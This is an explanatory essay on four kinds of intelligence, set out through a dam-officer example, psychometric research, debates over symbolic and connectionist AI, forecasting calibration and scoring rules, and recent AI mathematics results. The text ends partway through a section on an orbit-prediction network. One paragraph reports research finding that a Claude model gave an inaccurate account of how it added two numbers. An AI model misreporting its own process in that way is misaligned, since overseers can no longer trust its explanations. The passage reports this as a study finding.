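# Four kinds of intelligence: symbolic reasoning, prediction, goal optimisation and intuition

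## What the four kinds are, and what it would mean for one to carry over to another

The word "intelligence" covers several abilities. People call someone intelligent for deriving what follows from given statements, for judging well what will happen, for finding actions that reach a goal, and for seeing an answer at once without working it out. Psychologists have long asked whether such abilities are separate, and whether a person who is good at one tends to be good at the rest. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same about machines. This four-way division is a way to organise the subject, not an established psychological scale.

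An officer responsible for a valley below a dam may need all four kinds of intelligence in one night. Under her rulebook, gate two must open if it is shut and the water is above the red mark. The gauge shows water above the mark and the gate is shut, so she concludes that it must open. She estimates from the rainfall that there is a 30% chance of a flood before morning, and she has to decide whether to evacuate the valley. While she is deciding, a colleague who has worked at the dam for thirty years comes in and feels that something is wrong, though no instrument shows it and he cannot say what he noticed.

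When the officer applies the rulebook, she is doing *symbolic reasoning*, which means deriving new statements from given ones by rules that depend on their form. She could do it without knowing what a gate is, since "if A and B, then C" works for any A, B and C. Symbolic reasoning succeeds when it is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the given statements are true. When she estimates the chance of a flood, she is making a *prediction*, which means assigning probabilities to what is not yet observed, especially future events. A prediction succeeds when it is accurate. One dry night does not refute a forecast of 30%, but over many nights with that forecast, floods should come on about three in ten.

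The decision to evacuate is an example of *goal optimisation*, which means choosing actions by comparing how well their expected results serve a stated goal. It succeeds to the extent that it achieves the goal. Suppose the officer wants to keep total harm low, and counts an evacuation as a harm of 1 and a flood in a valley full of people as a harm of 20. Staying put has an expected harm of 0.3 × 20 = 6, compared with 1 for evacuating, so she evacuates. With these harm values, she would evacuate whenever the probability of a flood was above one in twenty.

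The colleague has an *intuition*, a judgement he makes quickly by learned recognition, without steps he could report. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) notes that Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the modern study of decisions, described intuition as subconscious pattern recognition. What counts as success is less obvious here, because a hunch about the dam is judged right or wrong by the same facts as a calculated forecast would be. Some therefore regard intuition as a way of thinking rather than a separate task.

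### Where such lists come from

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions from psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers. Some definitions reduce the four kinds to one. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, also by Legg and Hutter, defines intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals across many environments, so it consists entirely of goal optimisation. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six candidates, including IQ tests, reward optimisation and learning efficiency, and settles on prediction together with the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

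Chen takes a useful standard for such disputes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. When a definition replaces a vague everyday word, it makes more sense to ask how well it serves scientific work than whether it is correct. By that standard, the four kinds deserve separate names if separating them helps to answer a question that a single definition obscures, such as whether a good forecaster is also a good decision-maker. Legg and Hutter's definition leaves no way to ask this, because it counts forecasting only to the extent that it helps to reach goals.

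In his 1996 annual address, the president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence asked what sets intelligent behaviour apart from instinct, and named prediction, response to change, intentional action and reasoning. By prediction he meant imagining how things might turn out instead of having to try them. Three of his items match three of the four kinds here, but he listed response to change, which he contrasted with fixed reflexes, instead of intuition.

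He also showed that even "reasoning" had meant five things within AI, each from a different discipline. Researchers who drew on mathematical logic took it to be formal deduction, and those who drew on psychology took it to be whatever people do when they solve problems, however untidy. The biological view was that reasoning emerges from large numbers of simple connected units, the statistical view that it means obeying the laws of probability, and the economic view that it must also weigh values and preferences. Logic supplies standards for symbolic reasoning, statistics for prediction, and economics for goal optimisation. The biological view comes nearest to intuition, because a network of simple units can learn to recognise a pattern without containing an explicit rule for it.

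AI textbooks still describe the history in similar terms. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, contrasts *symbolic AI*, which grew out of logic, with *connectionist AI*, which grew out of biology and includes today's neural networks. It places planning on the symbolic side, so symbolic reasoning and planning, which is one form of goal optimisation, historically developed together.

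### Tests, correlations and g

Psychologists made their lists differently, by giving many people many tests and looking at which scores rose and fell together. The scores below are invented.

| Person | Deduction | Forecasting | Planning | Quick recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Ben | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Cleo | 50 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Dan | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Eva | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

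The average on every test is 50. To find the *correlation* between deduction and forecasting, take each person's distance from the average on both tests, multiply the two distances, and add up the results. Ana gives 20 × 10 = 200, Ben 10 × 20 = 200, Cleo and Dan 0, and Eva −20 × −20 = 400, for a total of 800. If both tests ranked everyone identically, the total would be 1,000, so the correlation is 800/1,000, or 0.8. Correlations range from −1, where the best on one test are the worst on the other, to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The other pairs of tests in the table have correlations from 0.3 (forecasting and planning) to 0.8 (deduction and planning).

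All six correlations are positive, and scores on real tests also correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and Charles Spearman first described it in 1904. Kyllonen's review for the OECD, *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, gives the example of the OECD's school tests, where scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving correlate at 0.8 to 0.9.

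*Factor analysis* is a family of methods for finding a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the correlations in such a table. The single dimension that summarises the positive manifold is *g*, the general factor. In the invented table, the best single weighted sum of the four columns captures about 69% of the variation between the five people. For real tests, Kyllonen estimates that *g* accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people in any one score. Psychologists still dispute whether one cause or many overlapping ones produce *g*. Either way, *g* describes differences within a group, and one person's abilities can still be uneven, as with Ana, who comes first in deduction but third in quick recognition.

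*Fluid intelligence* is skill at solving unfamiliar problems that need little prior knowledge, such as finding the rule behind a grid of shapes and choosing the shape that completes it. Kyllonen reports that it is nearly or entirely the same dimension as *g*. Psychologists contrast it with crystallised intelligence, which depends on acquired knowledge and peaks later in life.

The best-known scheme to come out of this work is Cattell-Horn-Carroll, named after three psychologists. John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a later version with sixteen broad abilities, from fluid reasoning and short-term memory to touch and smell. Kyllonen cites critics who argue that the evidence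 supports fewer, because the broad abilities overlap so heavily.

None of the sixteen is forecasting or intuition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the adaptation for AI, has the same gap. It tests machines in ten domains, places deduction and planning together under "on-the-spot reasoning", and treats probability as a branch of mathematics. We can't conclude from this that forecasting and intuition are not abilities in their own right, because factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it", in the words of the psychologist Johnson, quoted by Kyllonen. A battery without forecasting tests cannot produce a forecasting factor. No standard battery measures exactly the four kinds. The US Army Air Force may have come nearest during the Second World War, when its long list of tests included reasoning, judgement, foresight and planning.

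The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, visual-spatial, bodily-kinesthetic, musical, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalistic. He sorted them mostly by the material a person works with, so prediction, goal optimisation and intuition can each appear in several of his categories. A musician, for example, can predict the next chord, plan a concert and hear a wrong note at once.

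Robert Sternberg distinguishes analytical, creative and practical abilities. Sternberg, Sternberg and Todhunter (2017) explain in *Measuring Reasoning about Teaching for Graduate Admissions in Psychology and Related Disciplines* that all three use the same mental components but apply them to different problems: analytical ability to familiar but abstract ones, creative ability to novel ones, and practical ability to those of everyday life and work. In their study, 103 Cornell students watched short lectures that two professors had deliberately taught badly, and listed the flaws. Students who did this well also tended to reason well about research, but the scores did not group with those on abstract letter and number puzzles. Neither Gardner's theory nor Sternberg's has led to a clinical intelligence test, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, because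 the abilities they describe are hard to measure.

### Terms from AI

A *language model* is an AI system that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another textbook, stresses that such a model does nothing else when it runs, whatever human qualities people see in it. Guessing the next word of a finished document counts as prediction in the sense used here because the model has not yet observed that word, even though the word is not a future event.

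A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that this takes more computing power when the model is used and lets it break a hard problem into smaller parts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the steps help because each one makes the correct answer a more probable continuation of the text, though they may look like human reasoning.

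*Reinforcement learning* is training in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. The score may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly.

*Search* means examining many possible steps or plans before choosing one. A chess program does this when it tries out a move, the opponent's replies and its own next moves, and compares the resulting positions.

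A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that good benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tasks leave out much of the complexity of real work.

### When two abilities are different kinds

Any activity can be divided as finely as one likes, so a list of kinds needs a test for when two abilities are different kinds. Two abilities could plausibly count as different kinds if they have different standards of success, if they work in different ways, or if they vary independently, so that one can be strong while the other is weak.

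Symbolic reasoning, prediction and goal optimisation have different standards of success, so a person can meet one and fail another. Suppose the gauge at the dam has stuck and the water is actually low. The officer's conclusion that gate two must open is still validly derived, but opening it would be a mistake. Or suppose her forecast of 30% is accurate, but she makes the terrible decision to go home because she dislikes the paperwork. Intuition can't be separated from the other three in this way, because an intuitive answer is judged by the standard that fits the question.

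Intuition is distinguished by how it works, which many schemes deliberately ignore. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) lists ten faculties, including reasoning and "executive functions", which include planning. It sorts them by what a system achieves, regardless of how, so that the same measure can be applied to machines of any design. By that measure, a colleague who senses a failing gate and an engineer who calculates the failure get the same score. Sarah Constantin's *Distinctions in Types of Thought* sorts thought by how it works, into effortful and effortless, and into explicit and implicit. Intuition fits easily into that scheme, but forecasting and planning have no place of their own, since people can do either with or without effort. The list of four kinds used here mixes sorting by achievement with sorting by method, which is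 untidy, but dropping either would leave out something people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Whether kinds of intelligence vary independently is a question of evidence, and Gardner's theory shows how a claim of independence can go wrong. He held that his intelligences are independent, and pointed to people with brain damage who lose one ability and keep another, which psychologists call a *dissociation*. He and a co-author also conceded that a significant correlation between the intelligences would refute their independence. *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (Waterhouse, 2023) reviews the few studies that tested for correlations. One team tested 200 people on all eight intelligences and found that most of the scores correlated with each other. Gardner objected that the tests relied on language and logic. The team replied that the test of independence is whether the same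 people do well on different tasks, whatever the wording, and asked him to supply his own tests; no standard ones exist.

The evidence counts heavily against full independence, but Gardner set a stricter condition than a list of kinds requires. Height and weight correlate but are still different quantities. Even if two abilities correlate at 0.6, one accounts statistically for only 36% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation), so many people will be good at one and middling at the other.

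Machines' abilities can be even more uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, ten out of ten for mathematics, seven for on-the-spot reasoning and zero for storing new long-term memories.

### Three senses of carry-over

When people ask whether ability in one kind of intelligence carries over to another, they may mean any of three things. *Correlation* means those who are better at one tend to be better at the other. *Training transfer* means practice in one improves performance in another that was not practised. *Derivation* means one ability can be built out of another, or cannot exist without it. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, although each can be true without the others.

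Two abilities can be correlated across people even if training one does not improve the other. The officers who apply the rulebook best may also be the best forecasters only because they went to better schools. Drilling the whole staff in the rulebook would then do nothing for their forecasts. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, show that differences between people can be a poor guide to changes within one person. They had 101 young adults work on tests of memory and mental speed in about a hundred daily sessions over six months, and analysed nine of the tasks. Across people, the usual general factor appeared. Within a single person, from one day to the next, it was much weaker, and which tasks rose and fell together differed from person to person. This was not an experiment on transfer,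 but it shows that "people who are good at A are good at B" is not enough to conclude "if this person gets better at A, B will follow".

A score on a practised task may partly measure the practice, which makes the effects of practice harder to measure. In the same study, scores on the working-memory tasks, which require holding and updating information in mind, correlated with a separate test of reasoning at 0.82 to 0.96 before the daily sessions and at 0.50 to 0.68 afterwards. The drop was larger than chance would explain for two of the three task speeds.

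Training transfer can also occur without correlation. Suppose a course in deduction raised every forecasting score in the invented table by ten points. That would be transfer, but every correlation in the table would stay the same, because each person's distance from the average would not change. If the correlation between deduction and forecasting had been zero before the course, it would still be zero afterwards.

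Derivation can hold without either. The officer at the dam cannot compare evacuating with staying unless she has some estimate of the flood risk, so her goal optimisation depends on prediction. But given the harms she assigned, her decision depends only on whether that estimate is above 5%. If every officer on the river can tell whether the risk is above 5%, the more accurate forecasters won't necessarily make better decisions, and a course that corrects an officer's estimate from 30% to 40% won't change her decision to evacuate.

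## Symbolic reasoning

Symbolic reasoning uses statements built from parts, some of which are variables that can stand for anything. A statement's form is the way its parts fit together. Suppose the dam's rulebook has one rule about when a gate must open and another about the road below it. The table shows how the officer gets from these rules and her readings to a road closure, with the same derivation in nonsense words beside it.

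| Line | At the dam | In nonsense words | Source of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For any gate x, if x is shut and the water is high, x must open | For any wug x, if x is blick and the dax is tovic, x must zorp | Rulebook |
| 2 | For any gate x, if x must open, the road below x must close | For any wug x, if x must zorp, the fep below x must snarl | Rulebook |
| 3 | Gate two is shut and the water is high | Wug two is blick and the dax is tovic | Readings |
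| 4 | If gate two is shut and the water is high, gate two must open | If wug two is blick and the dax is tovic, wug two must zorp | Line 1, with "two" for x |
| 5 | Gate two must open | Wug two must zorp | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | If gate two must open, the road below gate two must close | If wug two must zorp, the fep below wug two must snarl | Line 2, with "two" for x |
| 7 | The road below gate two must close | The fep below wug two must snarl | Lines 5 and 6 |

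She uses only two rules of derivation. One lets her replace x with a name, as long as she replaces it everywhere in the line. The other, which logicians call *modus ponens*, lets her write B when she has both "if A then B" and A. If the first three nonsense lines are true, the last must be true, even though nobody knows what a wug is. Some similar-looking patterns are invalid. She cannot conclude that the water is high from "if the water is high, gate two must open" and "gate two must open", because the gate may also have to open for its yearly inspection.

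Long multiplication also works on the form of symbols, but its method fixes every step, whereas rules of derivation only determine which steps are allowed. From line 3 the officer could validly derive that gate two is shut, or that gate two is shut and gate two is shut, and continue like this indefinitely without closing the road. Each step is mechanical, but proofs are hard mainly because choosing the steps is not.

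Reasoning symbolically also differs from having a command of language. A fluent speaker may accept a bad argument because it sounds right, and someone who has never met the word "wug" can still check the third column. Symbolic reasoning differs from knowledge of facts too, since no amount of skill in derivation would have let the officer discover that her gauge was stuck.

### The claim that intelligence needs symbols

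Logicians of the early twentieth century treated their subject as a game played with meaningless tokens. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, describe this as the first step towards the idea of a *physical symbol system*. They define this as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are symbols joined in some physical arrangement. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. Unlike the logicians' tokens, these expressions can refer to things. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on the object.

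Newell and Simon's *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any big enough symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical claim that could be false. Their evidence was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles and played games, together with symbolic models of how people solve problems. They also cited the lack of any comparably detailed rival theory in its favour.

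Neural networks have since become that rival, and they mainly threaten the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. Newell and Simon were making a claim about how the intelligent system itself is built, not only that a general-purpose computer could run an intelligent program. Their claim therefore can't be defended by pointing out that neural networks run on digital computers, which are symbol systems.

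*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) gives the best-known argument that networks are built the wrong way. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that the officer warned the engineer can also think that the engineer warned the officer.
2. This is too regular to be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
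3. Symbols explain it. If thoughts are built from parts, the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order, and a mind that can build one can build the other.
4. A network whose states have no such parts could have one thought without the other. Training might happen to give it both, but nothing in its design would guarantee that.
5. A network that does build thoughts from parts is just a symbol system made of different material.

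*Systematicity redux* states the dilemma that the last two steps create for connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks. If their networks cannot explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if the networks explain it by running a language of thought, the theory is not an alternative to symbolic theories.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had never given up structured representations and had already made many attempts to build them. Paul Smolensky's method from the same year is a good example. Suppose the officer is represented by the numbers (5, 10), the engineer by (10, 5), the role of warner by (0.6, 0.8) and the role of person warned by (0.8, −0.6). The method stores who did what by multiplying each number for a person by each number for that person's role, then adding the corresponding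 results for the two people. "The officer warned the engineer" becomes (11, 10, −2, 5), and "the engineer warned the officer" becomes (10, 11, 5, −2).

Every one of these numbers mixes both people, so no part of the pattern represents the officer alone, but anyone who knows the roles can recover her numbers. In the first pattern, 0.6 times (11, 10) plus 0.8 times (−2, 5) gives the warner, (5, 10). Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that parts that are not physically there cannot cause anything and so cannot explain how thought behaves. The objection seems too strong, because the network's later steps can depend on the recovered numbers just as they would on a stored symbol.

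*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reported that, after several attempts, it was still unclear whether such models explain systematicity or merely allow it. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has made the same objection to symbolic models. A programmer can easily write a symbolic program that builds "the officer warned the engineer" but has no rule for building "the engineer warned the officer", so building sentences from parts does not guarantee systematicity either.

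Later experiments shifted the argument from how networks are designed to how they are trained. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught networks commands such as "walk twice" and the word "jump" on its own, and the networks almost always failed on "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small invented languages whose words kept changing meaning, and it combined new words about as well as people did. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still call this an accident of training. But people also learn language through a great deal of practice, and their systematicity may be partly an accident of training too.

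### How well people reason by form

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, uses grids of shapes with one cell missing. In an invented item in the same style, the top row has a circle with one stripe, a square with two and a triangle with three. The middle row has a square with one stripe, a triangle with two and a circle with three. The bottom row has a triangle with one stripe, a circle with two, and a gap. Each row contains every shape once and the stripes increase from left to right, so the missing figure is a square with three stripes.

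Applying those two rules is symbolic reasoning, but finding them is not strictly derivation, because other rules would also fit the eight visible cells. In 1990, Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell wrote two symbolic programs that solved Raven's items, one about as well as a typical student in their sample and the other about as well as the best. The better program could find more abstract rules and keep track of several at once. A high score therefore partly reflects the ability to keep several rules in mind.

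Peter Wason's four-card task, from the 1960s, is closer to pure logic. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter behind it. In early experiments with 128 people, about 4% chose correctly, and nearly half chose E and 4.

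Richard Griggs and James Cox gave Florida students a social version of the task in 1982. Four cards, each representing a drinker, showed "beer", "cola", "22" and "16", and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, but none solved the abstract version.

Both rules have the form "if P then Q", and the right choice in both is P and not-Q, so people who went by form alone would do equally well on each. One explanation for the difference is that people have ready-made ways of thinking about permission. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak found in 1985 that 61% succeeded when the rule set a precondition for an action without naming either, compared with 19% on an ordinary abstract version. This suggests that people can do well without a familiar subject such as beer.

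But the two tasks may be different problems. Students take the drinking rule as given and look for people who break it, whereas with the cards they have to find out whether the rule is true. Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that the common "mistake" is a sensible way to investigate a rule about the world. Someone who suspects that every gate that jams is rusty would do better to inspect jammed gates and rusty gates than thousands of rust-free ones. On this view, many people treat the card task as a prediction problem, and their low score is weaker evidence of poor logic than it first appears.

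A 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard separated the effects of logical form and belief more directly. People judged whether conclusions followed from given statements. They accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%. Belief had a large effect, but people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable, so they can evidently reason by form.

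### From school problems to open problems

Language models have shown similar weaknesses. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark. Most models' scores fell, although the form of each problem stayed the same, and they fell further when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores even more. Some models, when told that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, subtracted five from the total. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training rather than reasoning.

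Later results make that conclusion hard to defend in general. By July 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), several models could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Those problems had known answers, but in October 2026 OpenAI released results on open problems, which had no known answers for a model to recall. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

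Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the release covers 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems the model attempted. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so most of them did not come from just searching for a single case that breaks a conjecture. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

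The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, is about as pure a case of symbolic reasoning as exists, because it applies rules to expressions in a way that does not depend on knowing what a prime number is.

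The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the intended formal statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Computers can do these three checks by form alone. For the fourth, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory to judge whether the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have altered it to fit the proof.

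A proof can be valid without people understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a much shorter version of the proof from 25 November, which still has about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and does not prove thirteen of the statements it relies on, although the Lean code proves the theorem in full.

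### The task and the mechanism

If symbolic reasoning is a task, these systems can do it, because a derivation is valid whatever produced it. But correct answers cannot establish the mechanism, which is whether a neural network reaches them by applying rules to variables. Newell and Simon's account of problem solving helps to separate the task from the mechanism. They wrote that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. When a model writes proofs in Lean, the kernel is the test, and it certainly checks proofs by their form. The network is the generator, and it could in principle produce good candidates in a quite different way.

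Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have found evidence both for and against symbolic reasoning. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach, which was not the method it had used.

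Also in 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how language models continue patterns of made-up words in which, for example, the first and third words match. They found components that turned each word into something like a variable, others that worked out which variable came next, and others that looked up the word that variable stood for. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind must do, but the models learned it in training. Defenders of symbols can call it a symbol system implemented in a neural network, and connectionists can reply that the network had no built-in symbols.

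Reasoning models complicate this further because they write their steps down. Written text is stable, has separate parts, and can be reread and extended, much like the expressions in Newell and Simon's definition. A network together with its written work is therefore closer to a physical symbol system than the network alone, and the same may be true of a mathematician with a pencil. But the mechanisms that Lindsey, Yang and their colleagues traced handle short sums and three-word patterns. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

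## Prediction

If the officer at the dam gives a flood tonight a probability of 0.3, she must give no flood a probability of 0.7, because exactly one of the two will happen and their probabilities must add up to 1. A prediction can concern anything not yet observed, including past events, so she could also give a probability that a gate jammed an hour ago if she doesn't know whether it did.

### Calibration and resolution

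Suppose a valley floods on three nights in ten during the rainy season, and one forecaster gives a 30% chance of flooding every night. She is perfectly *calibrated*, which means that events happen as often as her probabilities imply, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which nights to leave the valley. Her colleague checks the rain upstream. He says 50% on the wetter half of the nights and 10% on the drier half, and floods come on half of the wetter nights and a tenth of the drier ones. He is calibrated too, but his forecasts also have *resolution*, which means that they separate nights when a flood is more likely from nights when it is less likely.

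Large groups of forecasters can be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas.

AI progress may be another subject on which good forecasters are badly calibrated. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them, was solved in November. This miss alone would prove little, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. But Alexander adds that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every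 year.

### Proper scoring rules

Forecasters are easier to compare using one number that reflects both calibration and resolution. The probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened is a flawed choice for this number, though an obvious one. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why.

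Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a flood is 0.8. If she reports 0.8, she scores 0.8 if it floods and 0.2 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The companion prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If she reports 1, she scores 1 if it floods and 0 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.80. Exaggerating therefore raises her expected score, as it would for any belief above 0.5 and below 1.

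A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, her expected score is

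*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

She can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, but she can reduce (*q* − *p*)² to zero by saying exactly *p*. If the true chance is 0.8, her expected score is now 0.16 if she reports 0.8 and 0.20, which is worse, if she claims certainty.

Over many nights, the average Brier score equals the uncertainty of the events, plus calibration error, minus resolution. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often floods followed it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those flood rates and the overall flood rate. At the dam, where floods occur on three nights in ten, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

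| Forecast | Penalty for poor calibration | Credit for resolution | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 on wetter nights, 0.1 on drier nights | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Someone who always rules out a flood is right on seven nights in ten, yet has the worst score in the table.

The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalises false certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who gives a flood a probability of 0 on a night when one happens gets a Brier score of 1 for that night, which later good forecasts can outweigh. Her logarithmic score is minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

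*If Anyone Builds It* points out that the logarithmic score is the only proper rule that gives the same total however the questions are divided up. Suppose a forecaster gives a flood a probability of 0.3, and a blocked road a probability of 0.5 if there is a flood. If both happen, she scores ln 0.3 + ln 0.5 = −1.90 on the two questions. If she had instead answered one question about whether both would happen, she would have said 0.15 and scored ln 0.15, which is also −1.90. Developers use this rule to train language models, scoring the probability that the model gives to each next piece of text. Because the scores add, the total for a document is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole document.

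Proper scoring also means that good forecasters with the same information should come to agree, since they are all scored against the same events. Skill at reaching goals doesn't lead to agreement in this way, because two equally skilled generals may have opposite goals.

### Prediction, explanation and intervention

Officers at a dam open the gates when the water is high, so floods are more common on nights when the gates are open. A forecaster who knew only whether the gates were open could use that to predict floods. But the open gates don't explain the floods, and closing them would make floods more likely. Records of what usually happens when the gates are open can therefore give an accurate prediction and still mislead an officer deciding whether to open them.

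People can sometimes explain events that they can't predict. Seismologists can explain why an earthquake happened where it did, but they can't say on which day the next one will come.

Even a conditional forecast may not show what an intervention would do. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if electing Democrats does not harm the economy, because a bad economy helps the opposition win and may then continue into 2027.

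One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to forecast but not for an AI system. The comparison works only if the circumstances include everything that affects both the election and the economy. Nobody can rerun 2026 with a different winner to check the answer, so researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

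AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them in about late 2025. The experts Alexander spoke to a year later thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

### The orbit experiment

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

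Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a network to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions. The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

To find out how the network did this, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to estimate the force of gravity on a planet at each moment. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network already relied on something like this law, it should need only a few examples. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and the network's estimates for the other points were poor.

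They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's answers. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three of the five didn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

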